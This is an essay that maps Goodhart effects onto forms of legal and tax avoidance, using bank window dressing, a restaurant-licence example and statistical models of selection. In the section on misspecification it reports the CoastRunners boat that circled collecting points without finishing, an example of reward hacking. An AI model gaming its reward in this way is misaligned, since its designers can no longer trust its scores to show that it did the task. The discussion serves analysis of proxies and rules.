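# Goodhart effects and the forms of legal avoidance

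## Legal rules as proxies, and the four Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide to something once people use it to control that thing. The British economist Charles Goodhart first made this observation about monetary policy, in a paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia's July 1975 conference in Sydney. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote his claim that any observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The law interests AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their designers intend, because designers train and judge those systems by scores. A system can score well and still fail to do what its designers intended.

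Lawmakers also use measures as proxies for their goals. A legislature that wants safe roads sets a speed limit, and one that wants to spare small firms some paperwork exempts those below a set turnover. People then arrange their affairs around these thresholds. Legal avoidance means arranging the facts, openly and without a false statement, so that a rule applies more favourably than its purpose suggests.

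Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, find that law and AI alignment share the problems of delegation, incentive design, and faithfully applying general principles to unforeseen circumstances. They mostly ask what AI designers can borrow from law. Lawyers can also borrow from alignment research, because its vocabulary for failing measures describes much of what happens to legal rules. Manheim and Garrabrant say their classification of Goodhart effects should help in economic regulation and public policy, but they do not apply it to tax schemes or loopholes. Matching their effects to forms of avoidance therefore extends their definitions and needs its own justification.

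### Rules and their purposes

The standard example in legal philosophy is a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The British philosopher H.L.A. Hart introduced it in a 1958 exchange with the American legal theorist Lon Fuller in the *Harvard Law Review*. Hart held that the word "vehicle" has a core of settled applications, such as an ordinary car, and a penumbra of debatable ones. Fuller answered with a fully working military truck that a group of patriots mounts on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but that doesn't settle whether the rule ought to keep it out. Fuller argued that nobody can tell what a rule covers without asking what it is for.

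Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, prefers another of Fuller's examples. A railway station forbids sleeping to stop homeless people from living there, and a passenger waiting for a late train nods off. People can argue over whether a truck on a pedestal is still a vehicle, but the passenger is plainly asleep, so he breaks the rule even though its purpose has nothing to do with him. Schauer also uses the truck example against Fuller. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies instead, nobody would have thought the rule relevant. The truck raises a question only because the word "vehicle" has a meaning before anyone considers the rule's purpose. Avoidance depends on the same fact, because someone who designs a thing to fall outside a word needs the word's meaning to stay fixed.

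*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer 1991) gives the general account, in which a rule is a generalization that officials treat as entrenched. For example, a legislature that wants only responsible people to drive, which is the rule's background justification, sets a minimum age of sixteen because age and responsibility tend to go together. The rule is over-inclusive, meaning that it covers cases its justification does not, because it bans some careful fifteen-year-olds. It is also under-inclusive, meaning that it misses cases its justification covers, because it lets reckless adults drive. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule has both problems, since it excludes a well-behaved guide dog but not bears or pigs.

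Entrenchment, the less obvious half, means that officials follow a rule's terms even where those terms give the wrong answer judged by the rule's justification. On Schauer's account, a rule exists only to the extent that officials do this. An official could instead treat every rule as a rule of thumb and look to its justification each time, admitting the guide dog and turning away the bear. Schauer calls this particularistic decision-making. He describes a police officer with power to ticket drivers who exceed fifty-five miles per hour, and only those drivers. She decides how fast a car was going, but not what speed is unlawful or who deserves to be let off. If her instruction were "ensure safe driving" instead, she would have far more to decide. Schauer regards these as points on a continuum, and real legal systems sit at various places along it.

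Avoidance is possible only when a rule is both under-inclusive and entrenched. An under-inclusive rule leaves out some conduct that its purpose covers, and entrenchment stops officials from extending the rule to that conduct. A driver told only to drive safely, with no numerical limit, cannot answer an officer by pointing to a speedometer reading of fifty-four.

Schauer adds in a footnote that an official who admits the guide dog seems to claim less power than one who stretches the rule to bears, because a legislature that named dogs may have meant to leave other animals out. He hedges the point, since it rests on a view about which official mistakes are worse. If he is right, it partly explains why avoidance works. A person avoiding a duty relies on the rule being under-inclusive, and officials have a weaker claim to correct under-inclusion than over-inclusion.

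When a rule grants a benefit, avoiders exploit its over-inclusion rather than its under-inclusion. Schauer's 2008 article discusses *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case in which the plain words of the statute on wills gave a grandfather's estate to the grandson who had killed him. Murder is not a form of legal avoidance, but a generously worded tax relief has the same structure, in that its words confer a benefit on someone its purpose does not cover.

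### Misspecification in AI and in law

*The governance misspecification problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, connects this account of rules to AI design by borrowing three terms from technical AI safety research. The ideal specification is a hypothetical one that would make an AI system behave exactly as its designers want. The design specification is the one they use to build the system. The revealed specification is the one that best describes what the finished system does. Misspecification is a gap between the revealed specification and the ideal one.

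The article's example is a program that researchers at OpenAI trained in 2016 to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. They used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and is repeatedly adjusted towards whatever earned more reward. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others, but they rewarded points because that was easier to implement, and they assumed that a high score would require finishing. The trained boat drove in tight circles, collected the same power-ups repeatedly, crashed into other boats, occasionally caught fire, and never completed the course. Alignment researchers use the terms reward hacking and specification gaming for cases like this, in which an AI system scores well on its reward or its task specification without doing what the designer intended.

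The article then matches the three specifications to three aspects of a law. The right-hand column below fills in the park rule.

| AI design | The boat race | A law | No vehicles in the park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal specification | Finish fast, ahead of the others | Purpose | Some mix of safety, clean air and quiet |
| Design specification | Collect as many points as possible | Text, with its proxy terms | The word "vehicles" |
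| Revealed specification | Circling, crashing, never finishing | Effect of the text as officials interpret and enforce it | What in fact stays out, and what still gets in |

A proxy term is a word or number that the lawmaker uses in place of a rule's purpose, and how well it fits depends on what that purpose is. If the park authority cares only about diesel fumes, the ban on vehicles is over-inclusive, since many vehicles emit none. If it cares only about loud music, the ban is under-inclusive, because most loudspeakers are not in vehicles. Both faults are distinct from ambiguity. Officials may struggle to decide whether a bicycle is a vehicle even when the rule serves its purpose well enough, and a clearly worded rule can miss its purpose altogether.

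Lawmakers often knowingly accept a loose fit between a rule and its purpose. "Speed Limit 55" is easier to obey and enforce than "drive safely", and the article, following Schauer, treats some over- and under-inclusion as acceptable for that reason. It therefore proposes modest remedies. Lawmakers can avoid using a proxy where possible, as section 1 of the Sherman Act does by outlawing combinations in restraint of trade. They can also write the purpose into the text, and review and update the rule often. The article acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence for or against purpose clauses. Its case studies all concern technology and were chosen as illustrations, so they show that rules fail in this way but not how often.

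Two weak points in the match deserve attention. The first is the notion of purpose. Many statutes contain a section headed "Purpose", and most legal theorists accept that at least some rules have one. The stronger claim, that every rule has a true purpose waiting for someone to articulate it, is controversial. A statute that passed as a compromise between parties who wanted different things may have no single aim, and it is then unclear what an avoider has defeated. (There is also a view on which loopholes need no gap between rule and purpose at all.)

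The comparison is also weak because in the boat race a single program has the specification and exploits it, whereas in law officials apply the text while taxpayers, firms and drivers look for ways around it. The "enforced effect" of a law combines what officials do with how everyone else responds. Separating the two matters because the people responding to the law are a second party with their own aims.

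### Goal, metric and cutoff

Manheim and Garrabrant state the problem mathematically. "Regulator" here means anyone who controls a system through a measure, including an engineer who trains a model. The regulator's goal G assigns each state s of the system a number, G(s), for how good that state is by the regulator's standards. Since the regulator does not know enough to act on G, it acts on a proxy, the metric M, which assigns each state another number, M(s). The regulator then chooses a cutoff c and permits a state exactly when M(s) ≥ c.

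Manheim and Garrabrant use the cutoff for simplicity, as one form of selection pressure among several, and in legal terms it is a threshold rule. In the driving-age case, M is age, c is sixteen and G is how responsibly the person would drive. A speed limit permits speeds below the cutoff, so it fits the model after a change of sign. When a rule imposes a duty, M(s) ≥ c marks the states in which the duty applies. For example, if a firm must register for a tax once its turnover reaches c, the law still permits every turnover, but the favourable side is below c, and people who want to escape the duty try to keep M down. A category such as "vehicle" also fits if M is 1 for things inside the category and 0 for everything else, with c set at 1. Manheim and Garrabrant do not discuss categories, but their model allows them.

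The model also shows how the legal and alignment vocabularies differ. Over- and under-inclusion describe an imperfect fit between M and G that exists on the day the rule takes effect, before anyone has reacted to it. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between goal and proxy caused by optimization. The reckless adult with a licence is only a case of under-inclusion. There is a Goodhart effect if businesses that the legislature meant to register start reorganizing themselves to stay under the turnover figure, so that turnover becomes a worse indicator of which businesses are really small.

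In the boat race, every additional point raised the reward, so the pressure on the metric never stopped. A firm facing a registration threshold, however, can stop once it is under the cutoff c, because going lower gains it nothing more from the rule.

### The four effects

Scott Garrabrant first separated the four effects in a post called *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which illustrates each of them with basketball.

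Regressional Goodhart arises because a proxy equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for a large error. Height helps in basketball, for example, but the best player when Garrabrant wrote was only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. The effect occurs with every inexact metric, even when nobody misbehaves. It is the mildest of the four effects because the option with the highest proxy value is still the best bet, although it tends to be worse than that value suggests.

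Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches cases unlike those in which the proxy tracked the goal. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, grew to that height because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the proxy may fail because it was a simplification that was accurate only near ordinary values, or because a different process takes over beyond some point. Wadlow's case looks like the second, since most tall people don't owe their height to a pituitary disorder.

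In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes on the proxy, or on something connected to it, in a way that does not affect the goal. Garrabrant imagines a person who wants to be taller, notices that height is correlated with basketball skill, and takes up basketball. Height is the goal and skill is the proxy. Selecting skilled players from a crowd would produce a tall group, but practice improves skill without adding height.

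Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent. When a regulator optimizes for a proxy, agents with aims of their own have a reason to make high proxy values coincide with what they want, and doing so breaks the proxy's link to the regulator's goal. Garrabrant's example is an aspiring professional basketball player who lies about his height.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish causal from adversarial effects by who acts. If a teacher alters test scores, the effect is causal when the teacher is the regulator and adversarial when the teacher is working under someone else's metric. Manheim and Garrabrant add that adversarial agents cause harm through the other three effects, by worsening the error in the proxy, pushing it to extremes, or intervening on it. One case they discuss at length is the "cobra effect", in which a reward leads people to manufacture the thing that earns it. Almost every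 legal avoider knows the rule and has their own aims, so almost all avoidance is adversarial on this definition, and the label adds very little information unless we also identify the mechanism. In legal cases, it therefore helps to use "causal" for any intervention on the proxy that fails to advance the goal, whoever makes it. This usage is broader than Manheim and Garrabrant's and closer to Garrabrant's original one.

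### Avoidance, evasion and the forms of avoidance

In legal terms, a player who lies about his height is closer to evasion than avoidance, because evasion means breaking a rule or misreporting the facts. Avoidance is like wearing thick soles when the league measures players in their shoes. The measurement is accurate and the player has concealed nothing, but the figure is still useless.

The IRS's *25.1.1 Overview/Definitions* (2021), part of the fraud handbook that the US tax authority issues to its staff, draws the same line between avoidance and evasion. Avoiding tax is not a crime, and taxpayers have a right to reduce their taxes by legitimate means. The avoider "does not conceal or misrepresent" but plans events to owe less within the law. Evasion requires an affirmative act such as deceit, camouflage or concealment. An example in the handbook shows that the form of a scheme is not enough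 to tell whether it is legal. A US business that receives more than $10,000 in cash must report it, and the handbook lists structuring transactions to avoid that report as a felony. Dividing a payment into smaller ones can therefore be a crime even if each payment is genuine, because Congress has made it an offence to divide payments for that purpose.

On this division, reward hacking like that in *CoastRunners* resembles avoidance, because the boat earned its points under the rules of the game and nobody falsified the score.

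Much of what lawyers call avoidance takes one of four forms. *The governance misspecification problem* supplies brief examples for all but the first.

- Recharacterization gives a transaction a different legal form while its economic effect stays nearly the same, as when a borrower "sells" an asset to a lender and agrees to buy it back later at a higher price.
- Transaction splitting divides one transaction, business or quantity into parts that the law treats more lightly than the whole. Arguably the computer clusters of the late 1990s belong here: buyers could link many machines, each too weak to fall under US export controls, into a system that outperformed most supercomputers.
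- Threshold-hugging keeps a measured quantity just on the favourable side of a cutoff. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified two of its chips to comply and sold the modified versions there.
- Working at a definitional edge means designing a thing to fall outside the words of a rule but inside its purpose. A 1967 treaty banned nuclear weapons "in orbit" around the Earth, and the Soviet Union developed a missile system that would enter an orbital path and come down before completing a circuit.

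The forms overlap. Nvidia's modified chips fall below a limit and are also new products that the company designed around the wording of a regulation, so they could go under either of the last two headings. The choice of heading affects which Goodhart effect seems to be at work.

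## How to sort an avoidance scheme by Goodhart effect

*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) numbers the four Goodhart effects one to four, and the fourth covers adversaries who try to game the chosen proxy. A reader who treated the four as parallel categories would put nearly all tax schemes in the fourth and sort them no further.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, however, adversarial agents work through the other three effects, so the fourth label, adversarial Goodhart, identifies who applies the pressure rather than how the proxy fails. Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists four basic ways for a metric to fail: regressional error, a model that leaves out something important at the extremes, a change of regime at the extremes, and a mistaken causal model. Adversarial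 Goodhart is not on the list. When several agents interact, he writes, they stumble into these failures or exploit them deliberately. Sorting an avoidance scheme therefore requires identifying how the link between proxy and goal breaks.

### Objections to the adversarial category

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a post responding to Garrabrant's original one, objected that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use. It also pointed out that the other effects have statistical definitions, whereas this one depends on agents. With mixed definitions, it is hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover everything. (The post disputes whether regressional Goodhart is a Goodhart effect at all, which is a separate matter.)

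By the time of writing, the post's author had partly changed their mind and accepted the mixed definitions as probably the best available. The author still found the category too broad, and suggested dividing it by what is wrong with the agent's incentives. An incentive may reward the wrong outcome most, or it may push the agent the wrong way only in some situations. For example, a tax of 10% on incomes up to some threshold and 15% above it gives bad incentives to people whose income is near the threshold. The agent may also have enough influence over the reporting to deceive the person it works for.

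Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had acknowledged in their paper that adversarial Goodhart was less clear than the other effects. He said a key point of his later paper was that all multi-agent failures are single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or coordination problems. This resolves the worry about overlap, since a scheme can be both adversarial and regressional if the first term describes what caused the failure and the second describes what kind of failure it is.

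The reply is less convincing as a claim about every case. Manheim's own list of multi-agent failures includes an opponent who directly rewrites the victim's reward function, and that failure isn't obviously caused by noise, extreme values or a mistaken causal model. The closest legal equivalent is getting the legislature to amend the statute, which isn't avoidance, so the exception matters little here.

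### Campbell's law

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial cases according to whether the regulator offers an incentive. Without one, the agent simply has its own goals and acts in the knowledge that the regulator will later select on a metric. They name their model of this case after Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. The model has two formulas:

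M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A · X

G_R and M_R are the regulator's goal and metric, and G_A and M_A are the agent's. X is whatever affects M_R but is not part of G_R. The agent chooses M_A after seeing M_R.

Suppose, for example, that four states of the world are equally good for the regulator, so G_R is the same in all of them. They differ in whether G_A is +1 or −1 and whether X is +1 or −1. M_A is +1 in the two states where G_A and X are equal, and the agent rules out the other two. This alone gains the agent nothing on average, since one remaining state is good for it and the other is bad. But the regulator then picks the state with the higher M_R, which is the one where X is +1, and this is the state the agent wants. If the agent had done nothing, the regulator would have chosen between two states where X is +1, only one of them good for the agent.

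Manheim and Garrabrant say that G_A and M_A are uncorrelated over all the states but positively correlated over the states that the regulator selects. (If G_A and X are independent, G_A and M_A are uncorrelated over all the states only when X averages zero, as it does in the example.) Manheim calls the agent's metric "a purely parasitic choice" because the metric is no guide to what the agent wants until the regulator acts.

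Manheim's real-world case is an electricity market that sets prices by solving an optimization problem with known criteria. The owner of power plants or lines can schedule maintenance to move those prices in its favour. He says that Enron, the American energy company, did this legally.

### Banks that shrink at year-end

Bank regulation provides a better-measured case. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, requires extra capital from global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure would endanger the world financial system. According to *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024), the committee identifies these banks by calculating each large bank's share of worldwide activity on 13 indicators, such as cross-border lending and the face value of privately traded derivatives. The bank's score is the weighted average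 of these shares, in basis points (hundredths of a per cent).

A bank that scores 130 or more is a G-SIB and must hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier assets more heavily. The surcharge rises every 100 points and reaches 3.5% in the fifth bucket. A bank that moves from 229 to 230 points must therefore hold another 0.5%. Most of the data behind the score describe a single day, the last of the bank's financial year, so the bank knows the date in advance.

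Banks can respond by window dressing, which means temporarily cutting their activity before the reporting date. In the Campbell model, G_R is the bank's systemic importance over the year, M_R is its score, and X is the amount by which the year-end figures differ from the usual ones. (The signs change because the bank wants a low score.) This extends the model slightly, since a bank alters X directly while the agent in the formulas only selects. Manheim and Garrabrant allow for this in a footnote and doubt that the difference is critical, but it does matter for choosing a remedy.

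In *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021) estimated quarterly scores for 166 banks in the European Union from late 2014 to early 2020. Scores fell at year-end by about 5 basis points on average, by nearly 20 for G-SIBs, and by more than 70 for some G-SIBs. Without these falls, up to 13 banks would have faced higher requirements in at least one year, and three of those would have joined the G-SIB list. Garcia and colleagues estimated the capital relief for the 13 at more than €31 billion a year. In *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2022) also found year-end reductions, which were larger at banks that had more to gain and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust.

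Neither result proves that the scoring rule caused the contraction. Garcia and colleagues name other possible causes, including taxes, contributions to deposit insurance, and customers winding down their own positions in December.

Naylor and colleagues separated these causes with confidential data on 70 banks from 2010 to 2022. They compared 15 banks that were usually within 40 basis points below a cutoff with 55 that were above one or far from any. Before the surcharge began to take effect in 2016, both groups cut their derivatives by about 5% at year-end, relative to the neighbouring quarters. Afterwards the 55 carried on as before, while the 15 increased their cuts to more than 20% in 2019. After adjusting for size, business model, capital and country, the researchers attribute an extra 8 percentage points to the scoring rule. This is about €30 trillion in face value, or 5% of the world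 total, and explains around half of the year-end contraction.

The timing matches the Campbell model's prediction, since shrinking for the reporting date became especially attractive to banks near a cutoff only once regulators used the figure. However, the gap between the groups narrowed to about 5 points in 2020 and 2021 and was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because some of the 15 banks had moved away from their cutoffs. The result for repos (short-term loans secured on financial assets) was only marginally significant.

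In response to the Basel Committee's 2024 consultation, the trade associations GFMA, IIF and ISDA denied that the proposals rested on robust evidence of window dressing. IIF (2024) called the possibility of window-dressing a score "remote", because scores are relative and the indicators have a low correlation with the total. The second reason has some merit. The 15 banks held on average about 3.7% each of the world's derivatives, and the indicator has a weight of 6.67%, so derivatives contributed roughly 25 basis points to a typical score. Cutting them by a fifth would lower the score by only about 5 basis points. But Garcia and colleagues found that G-SIBs cut nearly every category at once. They also note that a bank's score rises when its rivals shrink, so relative scoring gives each bank more reason to shrink too.

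ISDA, SIFMA and IIF offered another explanation in response to a 2026 American proposal. Banks periodically cancel offsetting derivatives, a practice called compression, and face values build up between rounds. Compression probably explains some of the year-end fall, but it could explain Naylor and colleagues' result only if it increased after 2016 mainly at banks just below a cutoff.

The obvious remedy is to measure an average rather than a year-end value. Garcia and colleagues cite earlier research on American banks in which greater use of quarterly averages undid much of the window dressing of capital ratios. A bank that wants a lower average has to be smaller for much of the year, which is closer to what the regulator wants. The Basel Committee still used year-end data in its 2025 assessment, but on 16 October 2026 it published final amendments to address window dressing (Basel Committee,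 2026). The Federal Reserve has proposed average values for some indicators in the American version of the rule, along with smaller jumps in the surcharge. EconoTimes reported on 1 December 2026 that the Federal Reserve was still preparing to finalize its framework (*Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*).

### Cobra effects

The surcharge is also an incentive. Garcia and colleagues say that regulators intended it to discourage banks from becoming more important, as well as to make them safer. This brings the case close to Manheim and Garrabrant's other class of adversarial effects, in which the regulator tries to steer the agent by changing what it wants. They write the agent's new goal as

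G_AR = G_A0 + M_R

where G_A0 is what the agent wanted before. The incentive has added the regulator's metric to the agent's goal, but the regulator's actual goal appears nowhere in the formula.

In a normal cobra effect, the agent finds and changes Y, another cause of the metric, which the regulator had not observed or had assumed would stay constant. In the story behind the name, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to kill. Y is the breeding, and the story ends with more cobras than before the reward.

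In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent has the same incentive but only selects, and the selection makes the metric's regressional error worse or takes the metric to extreme cases where it no longer tracks the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give no example, but their story can be adapted. Suppose that nobody breeds snakes, and the hunters catch wild ones only in remote forest, where cobras are plentiful and rarely meet people. The count of dead snakes then overstates how much safer the towns have become.

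A lawmaker may care whether a rule was meant to change behaviour or only to classify people, but this distinction is less useful for sorting schemes because an agent can select or intervene in either case.

### Three ways to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal Goodhart into three types by where the intervention happens. They define the types in terms of a regulator's intervention, and add that an agent can produce any of them in a cobra effect.

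In a shared cause intervention, someone changes a third factor that affects both the goal and the metric. Their example is a teacher whose students take two tests, with scores that correlate partly because both depend on a general skill at taking tests. If the teacher trains all the students in that skill, scores on both tests may go up, but one score becomes a worse guide to the other. The outcome may still be better than before.

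An intermediary intervention changes a step on the path from the goal to the metric. Once someone sets that step directly, the metric no longer responds to the goal, so the metric can improve while the goal stays where it was.

Metric manipulation changes the metric itself and nothing else, as when a teacher alters the grades.

Any of these can happen even when the regulator has understood everything correctly. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine someone who uses an accurate model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and then builds so many that they slow the wind. Likewise, a legislature can choose a proxy on good evidence, only for it to stop tracking the legislature's goal when people begin to act on the rule.

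### A sorting procedure

Manheim and Garrabrant do not provide a method for sorting legal schemes. The three questions below extend their definitions and are not their proposal.

1. Does the person choose among arrangements that would exist anyway, or change something in order to move the metric?
2. If the person chooses, is the arrangement within the range of cases that the rule's drafters had in mind? If it is, the effect is regressional. If it isn't, the effect is extremal.
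3. If the person changes something, does the change fall on a shared cause, an intermediary or the metric itself? All three are causal.

The first question uses a test from Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Causal Goodhart disappears if you choose a case that already has a high proxy value instead of raising the value.

Suppose a city wants its inspectors to visit kitchens where one mistake could make many people ill. The number of meals served would be the natural measure, but it is hard to check, so the city requires a licence for any food business with 30 or more seats in place on 1 March. When the city drafted the rule, restaurants served about four meals per seat each day, so 30 seats meant about 120 meals. A restaurant owner who has 40 seats and serves 160 meals a day wants to avoid the licence, and she has at least five ways to do it.

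| What the owner does | Seats on 1 March | Meals per day | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to an existing restaurant by a station, where customers eat quickly | 28 | 170 | Regressional |
| Moves to an existing kitchen that only does deliveries | 0 | 900 | Extremal |
| Gives up a third of her floor space, including part of the kitchen | 27 | 115 | Causal: shared cause |
| Switches half her trade to takeaway and removes the spare seats | 20 | 160 | Causal: intermediary |
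| Puts 12 chairs in storage for the day | 28 | 160 | Causal: metric manipulation |

The station restaurant is the kind of business the drafters had in mind. They knew that meals per seat varied, and she has picked a place where the seat count is misleadingly low. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, how fast customers eat is an "ignored additional cause". If such a cause varies as the rule-maker's allowance for error assumed, selecting on the metric worsens the regressional error. If it varies differently, or has a non-linear effect, the result is extremal. The delivery kitchen is an extremal case because it has no seats, so four meals per seat was never even a rough estimate for it.

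Giving up floor space is a doubtful case of avoidance. Floor space limits both the seating and the kitchen's output, so the owner also serves fewer meals, few enough that the city never meant to require a licence. The city still loses some information, because the number of seats is a poorer guide to how busy the kitchen is among owners who gave up space to fit the rule.

The takeaway plan leaves the danger as it was. Demand for meals determines how many people sit down at once, which in turn determines how many seats the owner needs. She has changed the middle step. With the stored chairs, she changes only the count. (If she left the chairs out and reported 28 seats, that would be evasion.)

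The banks' year-end cuts resemble the stored chairs, since the rule measures the balance sheet on the reporting date. One could also treat that balance sheet as a step between the bank's usual size and its score, and call the cuts an intermediary intervention. Which classification fits depends on how finely one divides the causal chain. The choice matters little, because the bank's importance during the rest of the year is the same either way.

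The first question can be hard to answer because people involved in the same scheme may have done different things. Suppose that a developer converts warehouses into delivery kitchens because restaurant owners want premises that need no licence. The developer changed something to move the metric, while a tenant who rents one of the kitchens chooses among existing arrangements. The procedure therefore has to start from a particular person's conduct. When an adviser designs a scheme and sells it to many clients, starting from the adviser's conduct is usually more informative.

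### Schemes with two effects

Manheim and Garrabrant say that the effects often occur together. A single scheme can be both causal and extremal. Suppose a restaurant owner closes her dining room and turns the restaurant into a delivery kitchen. The effect is causal because she has intervened on the number of people who sit down, and it is also extremal because she has produced a business for which seats are meaningless.

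One way to check is to imagine the same arrangement without the intervention. If the kitchen had been there before the city passed the rule, the seat count would have been just as misleading, so the extremal effect does not depend on what the owner did. The stored chairs fail this check because a restaurant that has 28 seats all year is an ordinary small restaurant, and the rule works reasonably well for it.

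*Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests why adversaries might favour such combinations. Few cases have extreme proxy values, and it is easier to manipulate a few cases than all of them. Someone designing a legal scheme has a similar advantage, since one unusual arrangement may be enough.

The forms of avoidance do not match the effects one to one. The procedure first sorts choosing the most favourable of several genuine options as selection. Recharacterization, transaction splitting and threshold-hugging usually involve changing something. Schemes at the edge of a definition often involve both a change and a case the drafters did not consider.

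A scheme with two effects may need two remedies. If the city counted seats on randomly chosen days, it would catch the owner who stores her chairs in March, but it would miss the converted kitchen, which has no seats on any day. To cover the kitchen, the city would have to count something other than seats.

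## Choosing the most favourable of several genuine options

Much tax planning consists of choosing between genuine options. A carpenter who sets up in business can trade in her own name, form a company, or go into partnership with her brother. She can put her savings into shares, bonds or a flat to let. The founders of a larger firm can choose which state to incorporate in. Tax law often treats such alternatives differently, so someone who knows the differences can pick the one with the smallest tax bill, without any scheme or disguise. If the carpenter forms a company, it is a real one, with accounts to file and assets that belong to it rather than to her.

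The carpenter's counterpart in the restaurant example is the owner who moves to the small restaurant by the station. Both choose an arrangement that the drafters had in mind and that the rule happens to treat more lightly than its purpose warrants, so the effect is regressional. Forming a company does change something, but the law offers companies to everybody, so it is more natural to describe the carpenter as choosing among existing options. That description no longer fits if she changes only the name on her invoices, or if an adviser builds an unusual transaction for tax reasons. It also fits poorly when the gain comes from a mismatch between two countries' rules, since each rule may be sound on its own.

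Manheim and Garrabrant model the error behind a regressional effect as normally distributed noise. In their model the regulator selects, whereas here the taxpayer does, which makes ordinary planning a non-causal cobra effect. Applying their model to tax extends it.

### The value of having more options

Let G be the tax that an arrangement should bear, judged by the rule's purpose, and let M be the tax due under the rule. The error is X = M − G. Suppose that G is 10,000 for every arrangement open to a person, and that the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1,000. She pays the right amount on average if she ignores tax when choosing, but if she chooses the arrangement with the lowest tax, she underpays by an average of about 1,540 with 10 options, 2,510 with 100, and 3,240 with 1,000.

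The rule is no less accurate than before. Its errors averaged zero only while people chose for other reasons.

For large n, the shortfall grows very slowly, roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of n. It is also proportional to the standard deviation of the errors. If people have 1,000 options, a legislature could reduce the shortfall to about 1,620 by halving the typical error, or to 1,540 by abolishing 990 of the options. Correlation between the errors also reduces the shortfall, because a mistake that affects every option equally gives nobody a reason to prefer one over another. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, the shortfall is half as large as it would be with uncorrelated errors.

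Usually the options do not all deserve the same tax. A legislature may tax investment in machinery lightly because it wants more machinery, and a firm that buys some to save tax has done what the legislature hoped. Part of the firm's saving is then deserved. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the division for AI systems, and it carries over to tax. When goal and error are independent and normal, selection pressure divides between them in proportion to their variances, so the error's share of the saving is

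Var(X) / (Var(G) + Var(X)).

With the standard deviation of the error still at 1,000, the average savings are as follows.

| Standard deviation of deserved tax | Error's share | Saving with 10 options | Of which error | Saving with 100 options | Of which error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1,540 | 1,540 | 2,510 | 2,510 |
| 500 | 80% | 1,720 | 1,380 | 2,800 | 2,240 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 2,180 | 1,090 | 3,550 | 1,770 |
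| 2,000 | 20% | 3,440 | 690 | 5,610 | 1,120 |

The undeserved share of the saving does not depend on the number of options. A person with 100 options saves more than a person with 10, but the same share of the saving is undeserved. This result depends on the normal distribution.

### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if very large values, though rare, are much more common than under a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from the same equation, M = G + X, and ask whether M still carries any information about G among the cases with the highest values of M.

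With normally distributed errors, the correlation between M and G falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. With exponential errors and a goal that lies between 0 and 1, it reaches exactly zero at some point, after which further selection neither improves nor harms the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law. If the errors follow a power law, the correlation can become negative. The expected goal first rises, then drops back to its level without selection. They call this a strong Goodhart's law.

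The negative correlation comes from a property of power laws. When an error with a power-law distribution exceeds some level, the expected excess is proportional to that level. Among the cases that pass a high threshold, those with the lowest goal values needed the largest errors to pass, so they also tend to exceed it by the most and are overrepresented among the highest scores.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn against selecting too strictly on a metric with heavy-tailed errors. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of 0.99 between metric and goal may not justify being choosier than the top 14%, and safely taking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. They find that selection can go much further before it does harm when the goal also has a heavy tail, and that the metric remains an excellent guide if the error has the thinner tail of the two.

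These results assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and change the labels. They call the effect "strong" only when the goal falls to its minimum, and "benign" when the correlation fades but the goal still rises to its maximum. If goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the effect is benign whether or not they are correlated. The effect is strong in a heavy-tailed example they construct, in which large errors go with low goals. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because a given large error then indicates an even lower goal.

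If the Goodhart effect is benign, the carpenter's search for a low bill still leads her towards arrangements that should be taxed lightly. If it is weak, the arrangement with the lowest bill may be one that should be taxed as much as one picked at random, and her whole saving would then be due to error in the bill. If it is strong, the arrangement with the lowest bill is among those that should be taxed most.

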